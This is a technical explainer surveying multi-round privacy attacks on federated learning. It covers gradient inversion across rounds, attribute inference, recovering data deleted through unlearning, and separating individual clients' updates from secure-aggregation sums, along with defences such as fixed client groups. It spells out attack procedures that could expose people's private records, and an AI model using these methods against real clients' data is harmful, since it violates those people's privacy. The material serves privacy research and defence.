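Each entry of a gradient gives the attacker one equation about the client's data, and each pixel value is one unknown. *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) counts both for LeNet-5, a small image network whose gradient has about 50,000 entries. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has $3 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 = 393{,}216$ pixel values. There are about eight times as many unknowns as equations, so many different batches produce the same gradient, and no search can identify the real one. Eight gradients of the same batch, each computed at a different global model, give about 400,000 equations.

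Eight is a minimum, because some of the equations are useless. Neurons that output zero contribute nothing, and convolutional layers add constraints that don't narrow down the input. If the global model barely moves between two rounds, the second gradient mostly repeats the first.

Extra rounds can also help when one gradient already supplies more than enough equations. ResNet-18, a larger network, has about 11 million parameters, while eight ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels have about 1.2 million pixel values, yet Li and colleagues got better pictures from ten gradients than from fewer. The difficulty in that case is the search, which can settle on a wrong batch that no small change to the pixels improves. Small changes can usually still improve that batch's match to another round's gradient, so using the other rounds can move the search along.

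### What linear regression never gives away

More rounds don't always lead to the records, even when the equations far outnumber the unknowns. Suppose a client fits a linear regression with $d$ weights and no bias, and uses all $n$ of its records in every step. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct answers in a vector $y$. With the loss from the earlier linear example, the gradient is

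$$g(w) = \frac{1}{n} X^\top (Xw - y) = Aw - b, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X, \quad b = \frac{1}{n} X^\top y$$

The records affect the gradient only through $A$ and $b$. Subtracting the gradients of two rounds removes $b$:

$$g(w_i) - g(w_0) = A\,(w_i - w_0)$$

If the observer has $d + 1$ rounds, and the $d$ differences between the models from those rounds are linearly independent, these equations determine $A$, and then $b = A w_0 - g(w_0)$. The observer can then predict the client's gradient at any model, so further rounds provide no new information.

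Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and a client has two records, $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, each an input followed by its answer. The gradient is $-5.5$ at $w = 0$ and $7$ at $w = 1$, so $A = 12.5$ and $b = 5.5$. A client with the records $(5, 2.2)$ and $(0, 0.4)$ instead would send exactly the same gradients at every $w$. In general, multiplying both $X$ and $y$ by any rotation matrix leaves $A$ and $b$ unchanged, and there are infinitely many rotations.

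A bias acts like an extra column of ones in $X$, so the observer also learns the average of the records, which narrows the possibilities. If a client has two records, the average and the spread around it determine both, apart from their order. With three or more, infinitely many sets of records remain possible. Background knowledge can rule out some of them, such as the fact that an input must be a whole number.

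The client's best local model, the one that fits its own data most closely, does leak. It is the point where the client's gradient is zero, $w^* = A^{-1} b$, or 0.44 in the example. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, prove that an eavesdropper can recover it exactly from $d + 1$ exchanges with a client that trains on its full data, however many local steps the client takes. The reason is that each local step multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by the same matrix. After $u$ steps, the delta is

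$$\Delta = \big[(I - \eta A)^u - I\big]\,(w_t - w^*)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is still a linear function of the starting model, and it is zero at $w^*$. The attack fits that linear relation to the observed pairs of starting models and deltas, then reads off the starting model that would give a delta of zero. Diana and colleagues also show that, with one full-batch step per round, the number of exchanges any attacker needs grows at least in proportion to $d$.

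A model that fits one client closely can expose facts about the people in its data. Suppose the attacker knows everything about each person except one yes-or-no attribute, such as whether they smoke, and also knows the value the model predicts, such as their medical costs. The attacker tries both answers in the client's model and keeps the one with the smaller error. If $\theta_s$ is the model's weight for the attribute and MSE is its mean squared error on the client's records, the share of correct guesses is at least

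$$1 - \frac{4\,\text{MSE}}{\theta_s^2}$$

because a guess can only be wrong if the model misses that person's value by at least half of $\theta_s$. With a weight of 4 and an MSE of 1, the attacker gets at least 75% right.

Diana and colleagues then tried the idea on small neural networks that predict income from US census records. They had no exact method for finding the best local model there, so their passive attacker used the last model the client returned. It guessed people's gender correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for an attack based on matching gradients. A malicious server could do better by sending the client a version of the client's own last model for 50 extra rounds, so that the client kept training towards its own optimum. The guesses were then right 94.3% of the time, the same as with the best local model itself. However, these attacks assume an attacker who already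 knows everyone's income, age and occupation, which is unusual.

### Why mini-batches and neural networks differ

With mini-batches, each round has its own $A$ and $b$, so subtracting one round's gradient from another's no longer isolates either. This variation is noise for an observer trying to estimate the best local model. In Diana and colleagues' analysis, the error bound shrinks as the observer collects more exchanges and grows with the noise in the client's steps. In a small test with two clients and 11 weights, an observer who saw 12 exchanges came closer to the best local model when the batches were larger.

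Smaller batches can help an observer reconstruct the records because each gradient sums over fewer of them. With a batch of one, the observer can recover the record directly from the gradient.

In a neural network, no fixed $A$ and $b$ can summarise even a full-batch client's gradients, because each record's share of the gradient changes differently as the model changes. A neuron that three records activate in one round may respond to only one of them after the model changes, and dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then gives that record exactly. More rounds may therefore separate the records, which they can never do in linear regression. But an attacker can't tell from the linear case how many rounds this will take.

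### One reconstruction per round

TGIAs-RO, the attack by Li and colleagues, needs several gradients of the same batch under FedSGD. Its goal is a single set of images that matches all of them:

$$\min_{\hat X} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, \lVert g(w_t; \hat X, Y) - g_t^* \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of gradients, $g_t^*$ is the one observed in round $t$, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. If the attacker minimised this sum directly, one bad round could spoil the images for all the others. The attack therefore lets each round produce its own reconstruction and combines them at intervals:

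1. Recover the labels behind each gradient from the last layer, and pick out $T$ gradients that appear to come from the same batch.
2. Fill a batch with random noise. For each gradient separately, start from this batch and adjust the pixels for a fixed number of steps to match that gradient alone. This gives $T$ versions of the images.
3. Combine the $T$ versions into one batch, using a rule that ignores outliers.
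4. Start again from the combined batch, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images stop improving.

The rule in step 3 can be the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. The median works pixel by pixel. If five versions give a pixel the values 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.99, the average is 0.65 but the median is 0.45, so the two failed versions have almost no effect. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each pixel and averages the rest. Krum keeps one whole version, the one closest to its neighbours. All three gave better images than a plain average.

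Restarting every version from the same batch should also keep the images in the same order, which the replay attack couldn't do for its separate passes.

Li and colleagues prove that the median version converges to within a fixed distance of the true images if fewer than half of the reconstructions fail. The distance is small if the successful rounds would change the pixels in similar ways. But the theorem assumes that each round's objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This can't hold for 128 images and a LeNet-5 gradient, because there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the pixels can always change slightly in some directions without affecting the match. The assumption therefore fails when extra rounds are needed. The theorem has an extension to non-convex objectives, but the experiments are better evidence that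 the method works.

The table compares the PSNR, in decibels, of reconstructions from one gradient with that of reconstructions from ten. The middle column is a control in which the attacker ran the search on one gradient from several random starts and combined the results with the same kind of rule.

| Batch size | One gradient | One gradient, several starts | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
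| 8 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
| 16 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 19.4 |

Using several gradients instead of one lowers the typical pixel error at batch size 8 from about 22% of the full range to about 8%. Running the search from several starting points on one gradient gives almost none of that improvement, so most of it must come from the additional gradients. The one-gradient attack is the old squared-distance search by Zhu and colleagues, so the gap is larger than it would be against a stronger single-round attack. Li and colleagues compared TGIAs-RO with five single-round attacks, including the cosine version, on ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, and only TGIAs-RO exceeded 15 dB.

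Knowledge about what photographs look like still helps when an attack combines several rounds. On CIFAR-10 images in batches of 16, adding the smoothness term to TGIAs-RO raised reconstruction quality from 22.3 to 24.9 dB.

The same procedure works on text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the attacker searches for embeddings and looks up the nearest word for each. Li and colleagues tested this on business news from Reuters, in batches of eight passages of about 30 words. On a network with three convolutional layers, the attack recovered 31.3% of the words from one gradient, 41.0% from five and 60.9% from ten. With one layer, the rates were 78.1%, 87.1% and 91.8%. These are best-case figures because the measure is the maximum share of words recovered.

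Extra rounds help separate passages that get mixed together in the reconstruction. In the published examples, reconstruction from one gradient puts words from a passage about a company's takeover into a report about investment firms selling shares in another company. With ten gradients, the passages are separate, and most of the remaining errors are single wrong words, such as "system" for "group", so a reader would learn who had sold what.

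### Finding the same batch again

Combining rounds depends on having several gradients from the same batch. In FedSGD as McMahan and colleagues defined it, a client's gradients all meet this condition because the client uses its whole dataset in every round. If the client splits its data into batches, the attacker has to work out which gradients came from the same batch.

TGIAs-RO groups the gradients whose batches have the same recovered labels, then uses cosine similarity between gradients to separate different batches that happen to share their labels. Li and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with gradients from five epochs (passes over the data). The grouping was perfect with 100 classes. With ten classes, it was 76.3% accurate for batches of 16, 87.9% for batches of 32 and 100% for batches of 64. Larger batches are easier to tell apart because two of them are less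 likely to contain the same number of images from every class. An accuracy of 76% is enough if the errors are spread evenly, since the median can tolerate a minority of gradients from the wrong batch.

The grouping also means the attack works on clients that take part only occasionally. In a separate test with 20 clients, each holding 100 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker waited until it had ten gradients of the same batch of eight images. PSNR was 24.4 dB when every client took part in every round, 22.3 dB when the server sampled a fifth of them, and 21.8 dB when it sampled a tenth. The drop is small because the ten gradients don't have to come from consecutive rounds. But they do have to come from the same batch, and a client that drew eight of its 100 images at random each time would repeat a given batch only about once in 186 billion draws. The result therefore applies only to clients that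 divide their data into batches once and keep the same batches.

*Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (Geng, Mou and colleagues, 2021) included among its improvements the use of several updates on one fixed batch. Most training software reshuffles the data every epoch, so Xu and colleagues extended the idea to reshuffled data. Their AGIC attack looks for individual images that recur instead of whole batches. It first makes a rough reconstruction from each update separately. It then blurs the results slightly and pairs the most similar images from two epochs, considering only pairs whose recovered labels agree. Finally, it reconstructs the images again, treating each matched pair as a single image that must fit both updates.

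AGIC correctly paired about 98% of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images with one image per batch. With four per batch, it paired 70.5%, or 50.9% without the labels and the blurring. The pairing depends on rough reconstructions that are already recognisable, so it works worst when the attacker most needs more information. Combining two epochs also improved the reconstructions only modestly. For single images, the first epoch alone gave 20.4 dB, the second alone gave 19.1 dB and the two together gave 21.5 dB. For FedAvg clients taking four local steps on batches of two, a second epoch added 1.0 dB, but Xu and colleagues assumed in that test that the attacker already knew which updates belonged together. TGIAs-RO gained much more because it used ten gradients instead of two and had a weaker starting point.

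An attacker may be able to combine gradients from different records if successive records resemble each other. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what robots see as they learn to move around a building. The robots send a separate gradient for every camera frame, and consecutive frames show much the same room. The attacker trains a neural network on its own recordings to turn a sequence of gradients into a sequence of pictures, using each reconstructed frame to help with the next. In rooms the network had never seen, its reconstructions reached 18.8 dB and took under 5 milliseconds per frame, and the attack recovered the robot's actions almost perfectly. Bhujel and colleagues expect longer sequences to help up to a point, but warn that an ordinary delta, which blends many steps,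 may weaken the attack.

### When part of the model stays on the phone

So far, the attacker has known every parameter of the model, but some systems keep some parameters private. A federated recommender often stores each user's tastes as a list of numbers, called the user embedding, which never leaves the device. The server receives only the changes to the shared item embeddings.

A simple recommender shows why one gradient is then not enough. Let the predicted rating be $p \cdot q$, where $p$ is the private user embedding and $q$ the public item embedding. If the user's true rating is $r$ and the error is $e = p \cdot q - r$, the gradient for the item is $e\,p$. Suppose the server has $q = (1, 1)$ and receives the gradient $(-2, -4)$. This gradient exactly fits both a user with embedding $(1, 2)$ who rated the item 5 and a user with embedding $(2, 4)$ who rated it 7.

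In a later round, the item embedding has moved to $(2, 1)$, and the same user and rating produce the gradient $(-1, -2)$, so the error has halved. If the user embedding is $(1, 2)$, the prediction rises from 3 to 4 and the error does halve, from $-2$ to $-1$. If it were $(2, 4)$, the prediction would rise from 6 to 8 and the error would change sign. Among positive ratings, only a rating of 5 fits both gradients.

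Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, identify this shortage of constraints as the main reason reconstruction fails on federated recommenders. Their method, MGradInv, adds gradients from further training steps as constraints, which reduces the error and keeps the search from getting stuck. In a real system the user embedding also changes during training, but the method remained effective with gaps of up to 230 steps between the gradients. A server that receives a user's gradients only occasionally could therefore still combine them.

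### The same data in several federations

A client can also supply the extra equations all at once by training more than one model on the same data. A hospital might join two research networks with the same scans, or a car might send updates to two regional servers. *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) studies what happens if the servers follow their protocols but pool what they receive.

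The attack, Collusive Gradient Inversion, starts from one batch of noise. Each server calculates how the pixels should change to match the gradient it received, and one server combines these changes and updates the images. A plain average is enough if all the models have the same task. If the tasks differ, the changes can differ greatly in size and direction, and the largest would dominate an average. The attack then weights the changes by Nash bargaining, a game-theory method for finding a compromise from which every party gains. Huang found that the combined attack produced better images than a single server could, with and without common defences.

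When a client uses the same data in two federations, deleting each update after use does not stop the two servers from combining the updates they receive in the current round. Neither federation can detect this risk from its own records, and only the client knows that it has used the data twice.

### Subtracting the model from before a deletion

European and Californian privacy laws let people ask for their data to be deleted. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called unlearning, and many methods for doing this in federated learning rely on old updates stored by the server. After unlearning, the server therefore has two versions of the same history, one with the deleted record and one without it.

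The server could not separate the linear regression client's records $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, however many rounds it observed. Suppose the client now deletes $(4, 2)$. The server knows how many records the client has, so it can turn the averages $A$ and $b$ into the sums $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. These are 25 and 11 before the deletion, and 9 and 3 afterwards. The differences, 16 and 8, are the square of the deleted input and the product of that input and its answer. The deleted record is therefore $(4, 2)$ or its mirror image $(-4, -2)$.

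Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, built a version for neural networks. The obvious approach is to subtract the global model after unlearning from the one before, but the result also contains changes due to all the other clients. Their attack, FUIA, works on the stored deltas of the client that made the request. Write $\Delta_{k,t}$ for client $k$'s delta in round $t$. The server adds up the client's deltas, giving more weight to rounds in which this client's delta was large compared with everyone else's:

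$$G_k = \sum_t \gamma_{k,t}\, \Delta_{k,t}, \qquad \gamma_{k,t} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{k,t} \rVert_1}{\sum_j \lVert \Delta_{j,t} \rVert_1}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The server computes $G_k$ for both the original training and the unlearning phase, then subtracts. It treats this difference as the deleted record's gradient at the original global model and runs the usual cosine search.

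The approximation is rough because the two phases pass through different models, so the records that remain don't cancel exactly. Even so, the attack produced recognisable CIFAR images when each client held eight images and deleted one. It worked better against a fast, approximate unlearning method than against full retraining. With 256 images per client, it still worked against the approximate method, but after retraining only one of the four reconstructions that Zhou and Zhu show was clear. Reconstructions were less distinct when a client deleted two images, and some were missing when it deleted four. When a client with eight images left the federation, the attack recovered only part of its data, and that part was blurred.

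Someone who asks for a single photograph to be deleted is therefore most at risk. Zhou and Zhu tried having clients drop the smallest entries of their updates during unlearning. They settled on dropping 60%, which hid the important details of the deleted images but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 72.3%.

### When extra rounds stop helping

Late rounds help reconstruction less than early ones. Li and colleagues found that LeNet's gradients were more than 100 times smaller after 60 epochs than after the first. Reconstructions from a single AlexNet gradient reached 18 dB before training, 14 dB after 20 epochs and 8 dB after 40. Deng and colleagues found that MGradInv worked best early in training and got worse as the model converged.

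Adding rounds whose reconstructions fail can make the combined result worse. Once more than half of the reconstructions have failed, the median reflects the failed ones. Xu and colleagues gave updates from the first epoch a weight of 1 and later updates a weight of 0.1. An attacker with hundreds of rounds would do better using ten early ones than using them all.

The usual explanation, that a converged model has gradients of zero, can fail in federated learning, because the global model can converge without any client's gradient reaching zero. Li and colleagues prove that recovery is practically impossible when the gradients are zero, since every batch then gives the same gradient. But if the clients hold different kinds of data, each client's update still moves the model towards that client's own optimum, and the updates cancel only when they are averaged. A client with unusual data therefore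 keeps sending a sizeable gradient for as long as it takes part. Because the global model no longer changes, a client that uses its full data sends the same gradient every round, and the attacker gets no new equations. These repeated gradients help the attacker only if the client adds fresh noise to each one, because averaging them reduces the noise.

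## Recovering one client's update from sums over many rounds

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only sums of deltas. But different clients take part in different rounds, so the server can solve for a delta that stays the same while the others in the sum change. A client that sends the same delta every round is therefore the easiest to single out, even though its repeated deltas give the server no new equations about its records.

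### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each delta with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the messages. In the best-known protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its delta and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three clients have deltas of 4, 7 and 1 for a model with one parameter. They do arithmetic modulo 100, so 101 counts as 1 and $-15$ counts as 85. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 62, clients 1 and 3 share 35, and clients 2 and 3 share 81.

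| | Delta | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 4 | +62 and +35 | 1 |
| Client 2 | 7 | −62 and +81 | 26 |
| Client 3 | 1 | −35 and −81 | 85 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 112, which counts as 12 |

The server gets the right sum, but client 1's message fits every possible delta equally well, because each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. Real deltas contain fractions, so clients first round them to whole numbers. *DisAgg* (2026) reports that rounding reduces accuracy negligibly if the modulus is at least $2^{32}$.

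A phone may lose its connection after agreeing on its masks. If client 3 drops out, the other two messages add up to 27 instead of 11, because client 3's message is not there to cancel the masks 35 and 81. Clients therefore split their secrets into pieces beforehand and share the pieces with one another, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks.

Clients also need new masks in every round. Client 1's two masks add up to 97. If it reused them in the next round with a delta of 6, it would send 3, and subtracting the two messages would show that its delta had risen by 2. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, argue that MicroSecAgg, a protocol that saves communication by setting up its masks only once, has this flaw. But their attack may not work as described, because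 a MicroSecAgg client sends a number raised to the power of its masked delta, with a different base each round. To recover the masked delta, an attacker would have to compute a discrete logarithm, which cryptographers consider infeasible for exponents this large.

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the deltas in a round. The guarantee applies to one round at a time and doesn't limit what the sums from several rounds reveal together. Proofs of multi-round security usually leave this gap open. For example, *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that its servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum over any number of rounds, because the masks use fresh randomness every time. All the attacks below work on the sums themselves, so this proof doesn't rule them out. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (2026),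 which classifies the messages that federated systems exchange, concludes that a single-round guarantee is insufficient for training over many rounds.

### Two clients, then three rounds

In the simplest case, one round is enough. If two clients hold equal amounts of data, the new global model is the average of their two models. Client 1 doubles the average and subtracts its own model, which leaves client 2's:

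$$w_2 = 2w_{t+1} - w_1$$

No cryptography can prevent this, because the other client can compute client 2's model from the result that both are meant to receive and the model it sent itself. In a larger round, all the clients but one can pool their updates and recover the remaining client's update in the same way. The server can't do it alone, because it has no update of its own to subtract.

Over several rounds, the server no longer needs a client's help. So, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, give an example with three clients. Clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, clients 2 and 3 in the second, and clients 1 and 3 in the third. Write $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ for the three sums. If no client's delta changes, adding the first and third sums counts client 1 twice and the others once each. Subtracting the second sum removes the others:

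$$\Delta_1 = \frac{S_1 + S_3 - S_2}{2}$$

With the deltas 4, 7 and 1 from before, the sums are 11, 8 and 5, and the formula gives $(11 + 5 - 8)/2 = 4$.

If the deltas change between rounds, the formula gives the average of client 1's deltas in rounds 1 and 3, plus an error. The error is half the amount by which client 2's delta falls from round 1 to round 2, plus half the amount by which client 3's delta rises from round 2 to round 3. Suppose client 2's delta falls from 7 to 6 after the first round and nothing else changes. The second sum is then 7, and the estimate for client 1 is 4.5 instead of 4.

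### The participation matrix

For more clients and rounds, the server can set up the same calculation as a system of linear equations. The participation matrix $P$ has a row for each round and a column for each client, with a 1 where the client took part and a 0 where it didn't. In the example,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $D$ hold one client's delta in each row, and let $S$ hold one round's sum in each row. (If the clients have different amounts of data, each delta in $D$ is multiplied by the client's number of records.) Then

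$$S = PD + Z$$

where $Z$ collects everything that comes from deltas changing between rounds. The usual least-squares estimate of the clients' deltas is

$$\hat D = (P^\top P)^{-1} P^\top S$$

The inverse exists only if no column of $P$ is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many rounds as clients. Two clients that always take part together have identical columns, so the server can't separate their deltas. Isolating a single client can be much easier. If two rounds have the same participants except that client 1 joins only one of them, subtracting one sum from the other gives client 1's delta.

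So and colleagues show that random selection soon produces a matrix that the server can solve. Let $N$ be the total number of clients and $K$ the number that take part in each round. If both $K$ and $N - K$ are at least a fixed fraction of $N$, the server can recover every client's model after $N$ rounds with probability at least

$$1 - 2e^{-c'N}$$

where $c'$ is a positive constant that depends on that fraction. The number of rounds needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of clients. So and colleagues give a second bound for the case where each client joins independently with a fixed probability. For 120 clients that each join a tenth of the rounds, it works out at about 99.9%.

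Both bounds assume that the clients' models stay the same for all $N$ rounds. To test a more realistic case, So and colleagues trained a LeNet network on CIFAR-10 photographs with 40 clients, of which the server picked eight at random each round. They applied the least-squares formula to the 40 sums from rounds 1,460 to 1,499, when the global model had settled. The squared error averaged 0.0067 of the squared length of the true delta, so a typical estimate was off by about 8% of the delta's length. Gradient inversion on the recovered deltas then produced images close to the originals.

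An attacker can separate the clients best late in training, when their deltas are stable, but can reconstruct records best early. This conflict was milder in this experiment because the clients' data differed so much: each held 415 photographs of a single class plus 200 that all clients shared. Clients with more similar data would send smaller deltas late in training, and random variation from their mini-batches would make up a larger share of each delta.

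The result matters most for federations of dozens or hundreds of clients. To separate a million phones, a server would need at least a million rounds, and each phone would have to take part several times and send much the same delta each time. Random selection would also almost never produce two rounds that differ by a single phone, but a server can create such rounds by choosing the participants deliberately.

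### When the server doesn't know who took part

A server normally knows the participation matrix because it invites the clients. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server without the matrix can often reconstruct it from the sums and a log of how often each device has trained. Google's system for phones collects such counts to make sure that training doesn't drain batteries or slow devices down, and the logs contain nothing that identifies a person.

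Suppose the server arranges the sums in a table with a row for each round and a column for each parameter. Each client adds its own value for a parameter to that parameter's column only in the rounds it joined. Each column is therefore a weighted sum of the clients' attendance records, which are the columns of zeros and ones in $P$. With enough parameters, the table's columns span the same space as the attendance records, so the server can search that space for lists of zeros and ones.

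The sums alone don't show which list belongs to which client, and the search quickly becomes too slow. An earlier method for this type of problem could only handle lists of about 30 entries. The log helps with both difficulties. If it shows that a client trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10, the server can discard every list that doesn't match. The full attack has four steps:

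1. Reduce the noise in the table of sums by keeping only its $N$ strongest components.
2. For each client $k$, find the list $p_k$ of zeros and ones that lies closest to the space and agrees with the log:

$$\min_{p_k}\ \lVert M p_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k p_k = c_k$$

$M$ picks out the part of a list that lies outside the space. The rows of $C_k$ mark the periods the log covers, and $c_k$ holds the client's count for each period. Placing the lists side by side forms $P$, and least squares then gives an estimate of each client's average delta.

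The server can run step 2 for all clients in parallel. Without noise, it can also check whether it has found the true matrix, because the solver can prove that only one list satisfies all the conditions.

Lam and colleagues assume that the server can hold the global model fixed while it collects the sums. A client that trains on all its data in one step then sends exactly the same delta every time. Holding the model fixed goes beyond honest-but-curious behaviour, because the server delays training to spy on the clients. Lam and colleagues consider this realistic for an attacker inside a company who can read the updates and has some influence over when the model changes. A client that kept old copies of the global model could notice that it was receiving the same one again.

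In tests with random numbers in place of real deltas, the attack was given enough rounds and recovered the whole matrix in all 30 trials for every number of clients tested, from 16 to 1,024. The longest runs had 2,048 rounds. Each client took part in a tenth of the rounds, and the log gave each client's participation count for every ten rounds. The attack needed more rounds if more clients took part in each one or if each count covered more rounds. On a 64-core computer, it separated the deltas of thousands of clients in minutes.

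The attacker can compensate for noise by using more of the model's parameters, and even small networks have thousands. Lam and colleagues also tested deltas from real FedAvg training of a LeNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 200 rounds. The attack recovered the whole matrix in most settings, including all but two of the settings where clients trained on their full dataset every round. The table shows the share of the matrix recovered in some of the harder cases, where each client trained on a random 90% of its data each round.

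| Records per client | Mini-batch size | 1 local pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 6% | 66% | 97% | 85% |
| 64 | 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 128 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 128 | 16 | 59% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Lam and colleagues suggest that after a single pass the deltas are too small and too similar to tell apart, and that after 64 passes they vary too much from round to round. That doesn't explain why one pass makes the attack fail in two of these settings and has no effect in the other two. These variations come from the clients' own training and data, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work if the global model kept changing.

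Summing clients' deltas degrades image reconstruction. In one test where each client had a single image, reconstruction reached 36.5 dB from one client's gradient, 18.8 dB from the sum of two and 6.1 dB from the sum of 32. Disaggregation gives the server each client's exact gradient, which restores reconstruction to single-client quality.

Separating the deltas also lets the server attribute what it finds to individual users and build a profile of each one. Bonawitz and colleagues had written that a server might learn that someone in a group typed a given word, "but not which users". Lam and colleagues recommend that operators collect fewer device statistics or add noise to them. A log of the exact time of each training session would reveal the participation matrix directly.

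### Separating scores instead of deltas

An attacker who wants to learn only one property of each client doesn't need to recover millions of parameters. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) uses this idea in an attack called PROLIN, which can test, for instance, whether a client's data include a particular record. The attacker is the server, which has the participation matrix, follows the protocol and lets the global model change normally.

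PROLIN relies on a detector that scores a delta by multiplying each parameter's change by a fixed weight and adding the results. Because the score is linear, the score of a sum of deltas equals the sum of their scores, so the server can score the sum without seeing any individual delta.

Suppose deltas from clients with the record score about 3 and deltas from clients without it score about $-3$. In the three-round example, the server calculates scores of 0, $-6$ and 0 for the three sums. The same formula as before gives client 1 a score of $(0 + 0 + 6)/2 = 3$ and the other two clients $-3$ each, so client 1 has the record. This works even if the deltas themselves change a great deal between rounds, as long as their scores stay roughly the same.

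The full attack works as follows:

1. In each round, the server trains a new detector on data of its own that resemble the clients' data. It computes deltas from batches with and without the target record, and fits the weights that best tell them apart.
2. It measures how the scores are distributed in the two cases. The less the distributions overlap, the higher the weight $v_r$ it gives to round $r$.
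3. It estimates each client's average score $x_i$ from the scores $s_r$ of the sums:

$$\min_x\ \sum_r v_r \Big(s_r - \sum_i P_{ri}\, x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i x_i^2$$

The last term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few rounds.
4. It searches for the combination of clients with and without the record that makes the observed scores most likely, using the distributions from step 2 and the averages from step 3.

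In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the target record. Kerkouche and colleagues report the F1 score, which is high only if the attack flags most of the right clients and few of the wrong ones. Flagging all 50 clients would score 18%. They compared the attack with a method based on Lam and colleagues' approach, which first separates the full deltas and then applies the detector to each.

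PROLIN reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits when each client had 20 records. On pictures of clothing, separating the full deltas peaked slightly higher, at 83% in round 20 against PROLIN's 79% in round 120, but its accuracy then fell quickly, and an attacker cannot know which round to stop at. PROLIN generally needed about two rounds per client to settle.

These clients had between 10 and 50 records each, which makes one record's effect on the delta unusually large. PROLIN did worse as the datasets grew. It also did worse as the number of clients grew, though it declined less than the other method. Kerkouche and colleagues showed the effect of more clients partly through a different task, which was to identify clients that sabotage the model by training it to make more errors. With five saboteurs, separating the full deltas scored 100% among 50 clients, 69% among 100 and 21% among 200.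 An operator might welcome this use of the attack, since secure aggregation otherwise hides saboteurs as well as honest clients.

### Clients that always take part together

The least-squares method fails for clients with identical columns in the participation matrix, and So and colleagues used this as a defence in Multi-RoundSecAgg. Their scheme divides the clients into fixed groups of $m$, and in each round either all members of a group take part or none do. With eight clients in pairs and four clients per round, the server can choose any two of the four pairs, which gives six possible selections.

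The formal guarantee covers every way of adding, subtracting and scaling the sums from different rounds. If the clients' deltas never change, which is the worst case, any such combination that isn't zero has the form

$$a_1 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}_1} \Delta_j + a_2 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}_2} \Delta_j + \cdots$$

where the sets $\mathcal{G}_1, \mathcal{G}_2, \ldots$ don't overlap and each contains at least $m$ clients. The best the server can do is to isolate the sum of one group. A weaker guarantee might only require every combination to include at least $m$ clients, but that would allow $1000\,\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, which is practically the same as $\Delta_1$. So and colleagues also prove that any selection rule with the stronger guarantee must use fixed groups.

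In the test with 40 clients, grouping the clients in pairs raised the average squared error from 0.0067 to 0.78 times the squared length of the delta. The server's best guess for each client was then half of the pair's sum.

The price is that one missing client keeps its whole group out. If each client is absent with probability $p$, a group is complete with probability $(1-p)^m$. The server skips the round unless at least $K/m$ groups are complete, so the average number of clients per round is

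$$C = K \cdot \Pr\big[\text{at least } K/m \text{ of the } N/m \text{ groups are complete}\big]$$

So and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-100 photographs with 120 clients, up to 12 taking part in each round. The table's second column applies the formula to clients that are each absent 30% of the time. In the accuracy tests, absence rates ranged from 10% to 50%.

| Group size | Average clients per round (formula) | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data |
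|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | 12.0 | 49.2% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 50.2% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 11.8 | 49.4% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 8.4 | 42.9% | 39.6% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 25.7% | 22.3% |

Groups of three or four barely reduce accuracy here. Their apparent advantage over random selection when the clients' data differ comes from another part of the scheme, which favours clients that have taken part least often. Random selection with the same preference reached 47.1% accuracy. With larger groups, the server skips so many rounds that training slows. In So and colleagues' convergence bound, the number of rounds is multiplied by $C/K$, so if half the rounds are skipped, training takes roughly twice as many. When they doubled the number of places to 24 and made each group 24 clients, a complete group was almost never available and the model didn't train at all.

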